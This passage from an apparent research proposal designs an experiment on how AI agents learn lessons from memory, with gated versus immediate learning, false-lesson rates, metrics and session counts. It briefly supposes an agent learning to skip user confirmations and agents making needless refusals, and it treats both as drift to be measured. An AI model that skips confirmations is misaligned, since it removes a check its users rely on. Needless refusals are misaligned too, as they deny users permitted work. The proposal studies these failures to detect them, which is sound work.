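| Verdict ignored | The same tests and delay, but every lesson gets through | Whether the gate's decisions matter |
| Random gate | The same delay and acceptance rate, with lessons chosen at random | Whether a smaller memory explains the benefit |

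Every agent should get the same number of tokens for the whole stream, including those it uses for searching, writing lessons and testing them. Agents whose memories use fewer tokens should be free to use the rest for longer reasoning or extra attempts. The researchers should also record how long users wait, because a slow reply is more annoying than a nightly test, even if both use the same number of tokens.

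The tasks should return after gaps with new details, as in Continual-ARC, and should change in several ways. Chen and colleagues separate changes in subject, user interaction, and environment, then combine all three. Only some of the changes should be announced. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) has a useful test for software agents, made up of 60 sequences of three sessions each. The first two sessions set up or reinforce some knowledge, and the third tests whether the agent applies it properly, for example after a fact about the software's design has become outdated.

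The experiment should also vary how often lessons are wrong, because the break-even calculation depends heavily on that rate. Researchers could give misleading feedback in a known share of sessions, aiming to make about 5%, 10% and 30% of lessons false, and then check the actual rates. With the assumed numbers above and no raw records, learning at once should do better than gated learning at 5% and much worse at 30%. With records, the gated agent should do at least as well at all three levels. If learning at once still does better at 30%, wrong lessons must do less harm than assumed, perhaps because the model ignores them.

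For each agent, the researchers would report the average gain over the stream, the gain at the end, forgetting, and transfer to unseen tasks. They would also run drift probes on every agent at the start, at fixed points during the stream and at the end, counting both unsafe actions and needless refusals. Without these probes, an agent that had learned to skip confirmations could score best on every measure.

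Nobody has run this experiment, perhaps because it is so large. Detecting a rise in success from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 sessions per agent, which rounds up to eight streams of 200. The true number is probably higher because sessions in one stream share a memory, so their results are not independent, although giving every agent the same tasks would reduce it. Testing six agents at three levels of false lessons would need at least 28,800 sessions, plus the gate's own tests. A first version could test only three agents, one with records, one with immediate lessons and one with gated lessons, at false-lesson rates of 5% and 30%, which would take 9,600 sessions.
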